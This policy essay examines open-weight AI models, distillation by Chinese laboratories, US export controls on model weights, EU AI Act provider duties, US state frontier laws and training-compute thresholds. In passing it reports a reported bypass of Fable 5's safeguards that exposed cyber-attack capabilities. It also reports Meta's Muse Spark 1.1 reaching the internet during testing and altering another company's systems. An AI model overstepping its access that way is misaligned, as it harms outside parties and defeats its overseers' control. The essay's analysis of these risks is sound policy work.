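Two weeks is certainly too short for pretraining, but not for a last round of fine-tuning. DeepSeek's 800,000 fine-tuning examples for R1 averaged about 5,400 tokens each. At that length, 3.4 million exchanges would contain 18 billion tokens. To collect them in two weeks, Moonshot would need about three exchanges a second, which is feasible with enough accounts. Training K3 on them once would take

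6 × 104 billion × 18 billion ≈ 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP

which 20,000 H200s could do in under half an hour. In practice, preparing the data and testing the result would take much longer than the training. The timing objection therefore rules out Fable as the source of most of K3's ability, but Moonshot could still have used it to improve the model at the end.

Moonshot could also have spent months distilling earlier Claude models. The exchanges that Anthropic counted in February amount to 18 billion tokens, which is only 0.06% of what Moonshot used to pretrain Kimi K2.5 but about four times what DeepSeek used to turn Qwen and Llama models into strong reasoners. They could therefore have made a real difference to post-training. They could not have replaced the base model, and K3 would still have needed thousands of advanced chips.

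Nobody knows how many months distillation saves Chinese laboratories. If it halved the time they need to catch up (an invented figure), a lag of four to eight months would otherwise be eight to 16. The chip controls would then look more effective than the measured lag suggests, because the laboratories would be making up for missing chips by training on the outputs of American models. One test is whether the lag grows as American companies get better at blocking distillation. Elon Musk has said that his company also distilled OpenAI's models when it developed Grok, and that the practice is common in the industry.

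### Now the rival publishes the weights

The original argument depended on the best open models being American. They were in 2024, when Meta's decision to publish Llama 3.1 405B determined what everyone else could download. If Meta had kept it closed, everyone else would have waited longer for an open model as good as GPT-4.

Suppose an American company finishes a new model on 1 January 2027 and decides not to publish it. If Chinese open models are still about six months behind, anyone can download a similar one by July. The company's decision delays public access to such a model by about six months, which may matter a great deal if the model is good at attacking networks. After that, what people can download depends on Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

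The American government can't easily keep such a model out once it is public. Semafor's technology editor says in *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* that you "can't stop software at the border" and have to strengthen your own defences instead.

If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia's chips, American hardware made this open release possible. Because of the reversal, stricter enforcement of chip controls would now also delay the next Kimi model for users in India and Brazil, as well as in China, and for the American companies that build on it. People who consider open-weight models dangerous might welcome the delay, but it would hurt American startups that rely on these models.

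Chinese companies could also stop releasing model weights. Huang Zhenxin said that Moonshot had released its models openly since K2 and would continue to do so, but the Chinese government may prevent this if it goes ahead with export controls on weights. The best model the rest of the world could download would then again depend on what American companies chose to release.

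## Export law and weights that anyone can download

An American company that emails a model's weights to a customer in Shanghai has made an export and may need a licence. But the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do not cover the same weights once the company posts them on a public website where anyone, including that customer, can download them. US law therefore leaves the decision to publish a frontier model almost entirely to its developer.

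### The exclusion for published material

Section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations excludes technology and software that someone has made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for example through libraries, open conferences or public websites. The test concerns distribution rather than use, so a licence like Meta's, which forbade military use but let people redistribute the model, probably doesn't stop the weights from counting as published.

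The exclusion applies even to recipients the United States has specifically restricted. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that usually can't receive anything covered by the EAR without a licence, and Z.ai has been on it since January 2025 under its older name, Zhipu. An American company would need a licence to send Z.ai a model privately, but not to publish the model, even if Z.ai was certain to download it.

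Section 734.7 is a regulation, so BIS can change it without Congress, and it already has two exceptions. Published encryption programs leave the EAR only if their source code is public too, and some publishers must also notify the government. Since 2020, files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use to make a gun have stayed under the EAR even when posted online. BIS could write a similar exception for the weights of very capable models, but it would have to defend the exception under the First Amendment.

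### Encryption code in court

In the 1990s the US government required licences to export strong encryption, and two academics who wanted to publish encryption programs sued. One was Daniel Bernstein, who had written a program called Snuffle as a graduate student at Berkeley. In May 1999, the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled two to one in his favour. The majority held that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to explain ideas to one another, so requiring a licence before publication was a prior restraint, a limit on speech before it happens. The majority also found that the rules gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little access to the courts.

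*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests. The appeals court withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000 and the rehearing never took place.

The other plaintiff was Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. Officials had told him he could export the programs in a printed textbook but needed a licence for the electronic version. In April 2000 the federal appeals court in Cincinnati held that the First Amendment protects source code. That ruling stands, but under it the government may still regulate what code makes computers do if it has a substantial reason and restricts no more speech than necessary.

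It is harder to argue that weights are speech. Nobody can read Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights the way a cryptographer reads Snuffle, and a training program set their values. The nearest equivalent is object code, the version of a program that machines run, and the *Bernstein* judges expressly left open whether object code is speech. But researchers study weights and publish them to show what a method can achieve, and a developer's choices of data and post-training affect what the model writes.

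Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and argues that any licensing system for weights should have First Amendment protections regardless. The usual model for such protections is *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship, which requires the censor to decide quickly and justify any ban, and a court to review the decision promptly. Export licensing fits this model poorly because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the ordinary court review of agency action. Officials who wanted to license open releases would be safer with a new law that set deadlines and let developers appeal.

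### The ENFORCE Act and the NTIA report

In 2024 Congress considered the ENFORCE Act, which was mainly meant to give the Commerce Department more power. It would have let the department require licences for exporting AI systems that pose serious risks to national security, and for Americans' work with foreigners on such systems. The bill left most of the details to the department, which helps explain why McCaul could say that open models were safe from it while civil liberties groups warned of a ban on publishing them. The full House never voted on the bill, and it lapsed in January 2025.

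In July 2024 NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restricting open weights. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence, decide in advance what level of risk would justify restrictions, and be ready to restrict later models. BIS relied on this recommendation six months later.

### The control on closed weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, included the first US export control written specifically for model weights. It added entry 4E091 to the list of controlled items, covering the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers would have needed a licence to send those weights to any other country.

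BIS's reasoning was much the same as premise 2 of the argument against open release. Model architectures and code are often public or easy to reconstruct, so the trained weights are the valuable part, and thieves can instantly copy them anywhere. The agency worried that advanced models would help people build weapons of mass destruction, attack computer networks and carry out mass surveillance. It saw some risk of theft even in allied countries, but exempted companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries and territories if they met security conditions. A companion provision extended the control to weights that developers abroad had trained using controlled American technology. The rule placed no new restrictions on using a model through an app or a programming interface.

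The rule also required no licence for published weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security described this as consistent with its general practice and cited the NTIA report. Closed models weaker than the best open-weight model were exempt too, because a rival gains little by stealing a model if it can download a better one.

Suppose four American companies have each trained a model above the threshold, and that more training compute always makes a better model. All four models are closed until the third company publishes its weights.

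| Model | Training compute | Licence to export the weights, before the release | After the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, closed | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | Required | Not required |
| B, closed | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Required | Not required |
| C, which its developer publishes | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Required | Not required |
| D, closed | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Required | Required |

One company's decision removes three models from the export control. The developer of model A can now send the model's weights to data centres abroad without meeting BIS's security conditions.

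This reasoning assumes that C is better than A at everything that matters, but a model can be better overall and worse at a particular task. If A were the best of the four at finding software flaws, C's release would remove the control on a capability that nobody could download. BIS would also have needed to decide how to rank models, and different tests give different answers, as the disagreements over DeepSeek V4 Pro show. The reasoning also applies regardless of who publishes the model, so a strong enough Chinese release could have lifted the control on American closed models.

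Gomes criticises the exclusion of published weights for leaving most open-source AI development outside the export controls. Oddly, a company needed a licence to share its weights with one trusted partner in India, but not to publish them to the whole world, including the Chinese military. However, BIS designed the control mainly to prevent theft, which isn't a risk for weights that are already public.

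In practice, excluding published weights would have made little difference to the open models of the time. The control applied only above 10^26 operations, and training Llama 3.1 405B took less than half that. Even Kimi K3, which came 18 months after the rule, probably took only about a fifth of the threshold to pretrain.

### Non-enforcement and repeal

No developer ever had to comply with the control on weights. Compliance was due to begin on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) announced that the government was dropping the whole framework. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Kessler told enforcement officials not to apply the rule.

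The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until the Bureau of Industry and Security removed it on 19 November 2026 through its remote-access rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Holland & Knight notes that the repeal also covered the companion provision on weights produced abroad. Closed weights are still generally subject to the EAR, so sending them to a company on the Entity List still needs a licence.

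In the meantime the White House had come out in favour of open release. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a supportive environment for open-weight models and argued that American ones could become global standards in business and research, but it left developers to choose between open and closed release. The plan also called for stricter enforcement of chip controls, including ways to check where exported chips are. The administration evidently saw no conflict between the two policies. That is defensible if chip controls are meant to limit the scale of a rival's computing, since publishing a model doesn't give the rival any chips. It is less defensible if they are meant to delay a rival's access to the best models.

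### The letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Less than a year later, the same administration used export law to restrict a closed model. Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. The following Friday, the Commerce Department sent the company what ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* describes as an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one firm that it needs a licence for something, without a published rule or comment period. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had apparently called the administration about a way around Fable's safeguards. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the method was said to give access to unrestricted cyber capabilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing working attacks.

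The letter required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could have access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. This included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, because export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic couldn't tell quickly enough which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is the department's power under the Export Control Reform Act to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is an EAR provision that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

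Both grounds had weaknesses:

- The EAR defines technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. The letter didn't identify any item that Fable or Mythos was required for.
- BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code.
- The provision on military intelligence is tied to particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner in the world.

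A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, partly on the ground that it exceeded the department's legal authority.

On 26 June the department exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed offline until the department lifted its restriction at the end of the month. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, customers regained access on 1 July with additional safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions.

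The control on weights was still in the regulations, but to use it the department would have had to reverse its decision not to enforce it. Even then, the control would not have suited the case, because Anthropic was not sending its weights to anyone. The 2025 rule had deliberately let foreigners use the best American models while making the weights harder for them to obtain, whereas the 2026 letter stopped them from using two models whose weights had never left Anthropic's control.

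### GLM-5.2, one day later

Z.ai reportedly released GLM-5.2 the day after the letter, under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and redistribute the model for almost any purpose. A bank in Toronto that had been using Fable to review its software, for example, would have lost access on Friday. On Saturday it could have downloaded GLM-5.2 and run it on its own servers, and neither Washington nor Beijing could have revoked that copy by sending a letter.

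The Commerce Department had no comparable power over GLM-5.2. Z.ai is a Chinese company with little reason to obey an American licence requirement, and the model's weights were public in any case. The Entity List restricts what Americans may send to Z.ai, but it doesn't forbid them from downloading what Z.ai publishes. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, a letter to the company would have been just as useless. By Friday, people around the world would have had copies, and section 734.7 would have put them beyond the EAR. American export law therefore gives the government the most power over developers that already keep tight control of their models.

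Lawfare takes these weeks as further proof that denying models to others does not keep the United States ahead, but one release is too little evidence for that conclusion. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" when it came out, but it was still months behind the American frontier and did much worse in the simulated network attack. The bank in Toronto could have used it for much of its ordinary programming, but a foreign intelligence service that wanted Fable for hacking would have found it a poor substitute. The letter therefore did withhold some of the hacking capability the government was concerned about.

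It also gave foreign companies a reason to avoid American models. At the G7 summit that June, President Macron warned that American AI companies and the economies building on their models would be damaged if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight. National Law Review reports that in mid-2026, Chinese models accounted for about 61% of the text processed on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models. A foreign company that chooses one of them for its reliability may not switch back when access to the American model returns.

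### Where export controls can still act

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, September 2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Each of the several possible chokepoints would affect a different part of the problem.

The earliest point at which BIS could act is just before publication. An American developer's weights are subject to the EAR until the public can download them, so BIS could send the developer a letter the week before a planned release. It is unclear whether such a letter could lawfully forbid a public upload, and the prior-restraint argument from *Bernstein* would be strongest here. Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly approach, in which BIS would publish technical limits in a category it keeps for newly controlled items. Developers would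 then at least know in advance which models concerned the government.

Blocking a release would help only until a comparable Chinese open model came out.

A licence for publication would also be close to all-or-nothing, whereas BIS can approve some customers for a closed model or a chip and refuse others. Just Security points out that applying such controls to open models would require developers to check who their users are, which would destroy open access. It recommends judging models one by one instead. That would restrict fewer releases, but any model that failed its review would still have to stay closed.

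A voluntary delay by the developer avoids most of the legal trouble. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary process for frontier models. On 26 June another American company, at the government's request, gave its new closed models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. A company planning an open release could do the same with its weights, giving network defenders a few months with the model before everyone else. Tech Policy Press opposes a ban on open-weight models but argues that they shouldn't be exempt from requirements to reduce risk.

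Once a model's weights are published, controlling chips is the most practical way to limit its use. The November 2026 rule is meant to restrict the computing power used to run advanced models as well as to train them. That limits large services built on open models, but not a small hacking team that needs only one copy.

The EAR also restricts Americans from supporting certain foreign military intelligence services, even when the item involved is outside the regulations. An American engineer would therefore need a licence to adapt a published Llama model for Chinese military intelligence, although the intelligence service could download the model without one. This restriction probably has little effect, because ChatBIT's developers adapted Llama with no known American help and Chinese companies have plenty of people who can do such work.

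Cloud companies that run open models for customers are better placed to notice misuse, because they can see who is using a model and cut them off. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) says export controls fail to achieve their aims and favors relying on firms that provide access to models instead. But a user with enough chips can run a model without a cloud company, and the most capable adversaries are the most likely to have their own chips.

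Controls could also make it harder to build the next open model through distillation. If BIS can treat access to a closed model as an export, as it did in the Anthropic letter, it could require American companies to block Chinese laboratories from using their models. But Anthropic says the laboratories used fraudulent accounts, so a ban would achieve little without strict identity checks on all customers. The ban's legal basis would also be doubtful unless Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act.

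Reviving the repealed rule on weights produced abroad would not help against Chinese open models. Even if Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on controlled Nvidia chips, the training probably used far less computation than the rule's threshold of 10^26 operations, and the model became exempt when Moonshot published it. BIS could lower the threshold and abolish the exemption, but it still could not recall the copies people have already downloaded.

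China's government is the one best placed to stop the release of the next Kimi model. According to Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*, regulators led by the Chinese commerce ministry were reportedly talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July 2026 about export controls that might limit transfers of weights and training data abroad. Around the same time, President Xi Jinping reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a sign that Beijing can stop the outflow of models, not that it has decided to.

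## Who answers for a downloaded model under frontier rules

Export law has almost no hold on published weights. If anything binds Moonshot when it uploads a new Kimi model, or a company that downloads one, it will be the frontier laws of the European Union and the American states. Critics of open release think these laws invite regulatory arbitrage, which means avoiding a rule by using a product, supplier or place that the rule doesn't reach. They may have any of three gaps in mind:

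- **The developer is abroad.** A law may cover a company in Beijing on paper, but a regulator in Brussels or Sacramento can do little if the company ignores it.
- **The user isn't a developer.** A company that downloads a model and builds on it may owe none of the duties that the law places on developers.
- **Nobody can perform the duty.** No developer can monitor or withdraw a model that runs on other people's machines, wherever the developer has its headquarters.

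If an American company published a frontier model, American regulators could reach the developer easily, but the other two gaps would remain.

### The open-source exemption in the EU

The EU's AI Act places its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the company that develops the model and offers it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets and will enforce the Act, though the final interpretation rests with the EU's Court of Justice. Under the guidelines, uploading a model to a public hub for download in the EU counts as placing it on the market. The developer that uploads the model is the provider, wherever it is based, and the hub is not. Moonshot therefore became the provider of Kimi K3 in the EU when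 it put the weights on Hugging Face.

The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists what every provider must do:

- keep technical documentation for regulators;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Providers that publish their weights under a free licence, along with information on the model's architecture and use, don't have to prepare the two sets of documentation or appoint a representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary, because the weights reveal little about the training data.

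The exemption applies only if the licence is genuinely free. A licence that allows only research, or requires special permission above a certain number of monthly users, does not qualify. Meta's Llama licences include such a user limit.

No licence exempts a model with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 FLOP. Kimi K3 is over that threshold if Moonshot trained it on about 30 trillion tokens, as assumed earlier. Moonshot would then have to meet every obligation in the list and appoint a representative. It would also have to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. DeepSeek V4-Pro's pretraining took about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. Adding 10% for post-training, roughly the share DeepSeek reported for V3.2, would put it just over.

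### When a modifier becomes the provider

Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model becomes its provider only if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of this, the European Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third as much compute as the original model. In terms of the pretraining subsidy, the modifier becomes a provider once the original developer's share of the total falls below

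B ÷ (B + B/3) = 75%

Few modifications have come near this. Training Alpaca added 0.03% to its base model's training compute, and even turning V3-Base into R1 added only about 5.5%, measured in chip-hours.

Cursor would be the provider of Composer 2 in the EU, because it made the model by training Kimi K2.5 further, with about three times the compute originally used. Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, too little for the presumption of systemic risk. Composer 2 took about 2.3 × 10^25 in total, so it may be over that threshold if the Commission counts both companies' training.

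A company that modifies a model but can neither find out nor estimate its original compute must use a fixed limit. For a model with systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A third of Kimi K3's estimated compute would be 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so a company without that estimate can add only about half as much compute as one with it before becoming a provider.

A new provider that modifies an ordinary model only has to document its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model has systemic risk, the provider takes on the full set of duties, including notifying the Commission.

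Compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's danger. Removing safeguards can take minutes and far less than a third of the compute used to train the model. Because the one-third test is only indicative, the European Commission could still argue that someone who removes safeguards has changed the model's systemic risk enough to become its provider. But the Commission's *General FAQ* presents the test as the condition for becoming a provider, and most companies that fine-tune models will probably rely on that.

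### Licences that exclude the EU

Some developers try to avoid the AI Act by excluding the EU from their licences. Tencent's licence for its Hunyuan models states that it does not apply in the EU. Meta's licences for the Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, grant no rights to people who live in the EU or companies based there.

Such a clause can move the provider's duties to another company. Suppose a developer first offers a model outside the EU, and another company builds it into a product that it sells in the EU. The developer is normally the model's provider. But if the developer has clearly excluded distribution and use in the EU, including use inside other companies' products, the European Commission treats the company selling the product as the provider. That company would then have to publish a summary of the model's training data, which it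 has probably never seen.

Meta's clause may not clearly exclude use in the EU. It lets people there use products that others have built with its models, so an American company could sell a Llama 4 service in Paris with Meta's permission.

It is also unclear whether a licence alone can keep a model off the EU market when Europeans can download it from a hub, since uploading a model for download in the EU counts as placing it on the market. A developer that blocked downloads from European addresses would have a better argument that it had not placed the model there.

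In practice, these clauses mainly affect European companies that respect them. They do not stop a criminal in Munich from downloading Hunyuan, just as Meta's ban on military use did not stop Chinese army researchers from using its models.

### A company in Berlin

Suppose a company in Berlin downloads Kimi K3, fine-tunes it with 5% of the original compute, and sells housing companies an assistant that answers tenants' questions. The fine-tuning takes about 9.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 650,000 H100-hours at the speed of Meta's Llama run, which costs $1.3 million at $2 an hour. That much compute is still below both a third of K3's estimated compute and the fixed limit, so Moonshot remains the provider of the model.

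The Berlin company is the provider of an AI *system*, the Act's term for a product built on a model. Since August 2026, system providers have had to tell people that they are dealing with AI (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*). They must also add machine-readable marks to generated content, starting on 2 December according to Mayer Brown (2026).

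| Who | Role under the AI Act | What it owes |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Provider of a model with systemic risk, if training took more than 10^25 FLOP | Both sets of documentation, copyright policy, training summary, EU representative, notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| Hugging Face | Host | None of the provider's duties for K3 |
| The Berlin company | Provider of an AI system | Telling tenants that they are dealing with AI, and marking generated content |
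| The housing companies | Deployers, meaning organisations that use the system | Disclosing deepfakes and certain published texts, if they produce any |

If the company sold a tool for screening job applicants instead, the stricter rules for high-risk systems would apply, though the EU has postponed these until December 2027. The Act exempts some AI systems released under open licences, but according to Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, the exemption doesn't cover high-risk uses or the transparency duties. The company would therefore still have to tell tenants about the AI even if it published its own code.

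The Berlin company would have the same duties if it had built the assistant on a closed American model, so choosing Kimi has not freed it from any of them. The difference lies with the model's developer. Only Moonshot has to assess whether K3 could help someone attack a network, and if it never does, the Berlin company isn't responsible for that failure under the rules on models.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from a provider, test its model, have the model recalled, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine would be hard to collect from a developer that has no business in Europe and only publishes weights. A recall could end Moonshot's own distribution but would not affect the copy in Berlin. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports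 that the Commission's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical talks with companies and expects to use its formal powers when voluntary compliance falls short. Models on the market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1 and Llama 3.1 405B, have until August 2027 to comply.

### California, New York and Illinois

The American state laws don't cover Kimi K3, because its training probably took about a fifth of their 10^26 FLOP threshold. But suppose Moonshot trains its next model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and again publishes the weights.

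The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines deploying a model as making it available to others for use, modification or copying, which includes an open release. Moonshot would have to publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions by the time it released the model. If it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, it would also have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments. The law does not limit these duties to companies based in California.

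New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same thresholds but requires a link to the state. It covers models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A copy of the new Kimi model on a bank's server in Manhattan would arguably meet that requirement. An earlier version of the act also covered models distilled from frontier models, but the final version does not, so a laboratory that copies a frontier model's abilities with less than 10^26 FLOP has no obligations under it.

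Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the Illinois law, unlike the other two, requires large developers to have an annual independent audit. Disclosures to the state and whistleblower protections begin in January 2027, and the frameworks and audits follow a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

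Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that all three laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which includes every major developer in the world. That may be the correct reading of the laws, but American courts generally won't hear a state's case against a developer unless the developer has some deliberate connection with the state. Selling subscriptions to Californians would be a much stronger connection than uploading a file to a public website, which may not be enough.

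The penalties are also small. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, but smaller developers face no civil penalty under that clause. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to BillTrack50. Renting chips for a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would cost about $280 million at $2 an hour, so a $1 million fine would add less than 0.4%. A Chinese developer that only publishes weights has less reason to worry about a penalty than an American company, which has a reputation, government contracts and other business in these states to protect.

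Companies that download a model are mostly outside these laws. Under the RAISE Act, a company that only uses, hosts or builds applications on other developers' models is not a frontier developer, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. California's definition may leave a frontier model without a responsible developer. Suppose a Chinese laboratory trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes it, and a company in San Francisco trains it further with another 6 × 10^25. The finished model has taken 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, but the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 on the model, and neither company has. In the EU, the San Francisco company would become the model's provider, because it added 100% of the original compute, three times the amount required.

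SB 53 does not make developers liable for what others do with their models. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* contrasts it with an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed, that would have required developers to take steps against downstream misuse.

### Duties that end with the upload

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer perform some of its duties, even if it wants to obey every rule. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of this. It is a joint project of Z.ai, which releases such models, and the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI. The paper identifies which of the usual safety measures depend on the developer's control. These include monitoring and withdrawal, as well as fixes, which work only if the people running the model install them, and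 labels on the model's output, which users can remove.

Incident reporting also works less well for downloaded models. California requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, but the developer of a downloaded model might learn of an attack only from the news, or not at all.

Developers can follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that the code acknowledges that open models are hard to monitor after release, and recommends that developers concentrate on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to users. Tse and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and recommend that open-weight developers act at lower levels of dangerous capability than closed ones, because they can do so little after release.

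That advice is sensible, but it doesn't fully solve the problem, because some dangers come to light only after release, when someone finds a new way to use the model. The developer of a closed model can then change its safeguards the same day, which isn't possible for downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

### The voluntary American review

If the last good chance to act comes before release, open models need a pre-release review more than closed ones do. Yet CEPA reports that the voluntary US scheme that followed the executive order of June 2026 applies only to closed models. Under the scheme, companies give the authorities access to a frontier model 30 days before releasing it. CEPA also criticises the government for keeping the tests secret, which leaves allies unable to tell what counts as safe.

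MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that the review should cover open-weight models as well as closed ones. During a security test, a testing company's mistake let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet, and the model altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt that version from the same testing just because anyone will be able to download it.

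Reviewers can test an open model with its safeguards off, as the British and American institutes did with the closed models they compared with Kimi K3. They would then know what the public is about to receive, and the developer could still decide not to publish. This is a better answer than MacCarthy's to people who object that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless when users can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning or distilling them. That reply is weak because fine-tuning a closed model normally happens on the developer's servers, where the developer can stop it.

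A review can work for a foreign model too, since the two institutes assessed Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the weights. But the institutes had no power to delay the release. An American scheme that included open models would have the same problem with Chinese developers unless the government tied participation to something they want, such as access to American customers.

### How much escapes the law

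Most heavy users of open models are established companies, and laws outside the frontier rules still apply to them when they use a downloaded model. The Berlin company must protect tenants' personal data whichever model it uses, and a bank that discriminates against loan applicants is liable whether Kimi or Claude made the recommendation. Anyone who breaks into a network commits the same crime with a downloaded model as with a closed one.

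But these laws don't replace frontier rules, because they mostly deal with harm after it happens and depend on finding the person responsible. Frontier laws are meant to prevent rare disasters, such as an attack that kills dozens of people, by requiring the developer to look for the danger in advance.

Governments could also place duties on the companies that host open models or rent out the chips to run them. MacCarthy names Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies that American law could reach. The EU's rules for models and New York's law do not currently cover hosts, so this would take new legislation. According to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, would set one national standard with audits and incident reporting, but its duties vary with the developer's size.

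Regulating hosts would still not cover people who run models on their own chips. If those people intend harm, the only frontier rules that can affect them are the ones the developer followed before it uploaded the weights.

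## Whether training-compute thresholds still pick out the right models

Whether a developer has to follow those rules depends mainly on how much compute it used for training. The European Union sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP and the American states set it at 10^26. Both numbers date from 2023. They pick out the right models only as long as the models trained with that much compute are the ones with dangerous capabilities.

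### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers wanted to identify the most capable models before release without burdening other developers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that training compute is the best measure for this because it tends to rise with capability and risk, developers can calculate it early, and outsiders can check it.

The link between training compute and capability is strongest for pretraining. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) cites 231 language models, among which those from larger training runs predicted text better. Outside experts, including Heim, wrote the study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, and it does not state the Commission's position. Compute also helps to predict a model's average score over many tasks, but not its score on any single task. This is a problem for a safety law,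 which is mostly concerned with particular tasks, such as breaking into a network.

A threshold also spares developers with small budgets. At the speed of Meta's Llama run and $2 per chip-hour, reaching the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, and reaching 10^26 costs about $140 million. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 13 billion active parameters that the American startup Arcee AI trained on 17 trillion tokens, using about an eighth of the European threshold. Even a national project can stay below it. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model for the South Korean government's AI programme with a budget of about 70 days on 512 B200s, or 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% of the chips' peak speed.

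### Open models against the two lines

The table applies the usual formula to open-weight models and leaves out post-training.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining compute | EU line of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Above |
| DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Below |
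| Kimi K2.5, early 2026 | 32 billion | About 30 trillion | 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP | Below |
| Arcee Trinity Large, early 2026 | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Below |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | 49 billion | More than 32 trillion | At least 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP | Too close to call |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 104 billion | 30 trillion (assumed) | 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP | Probably above |

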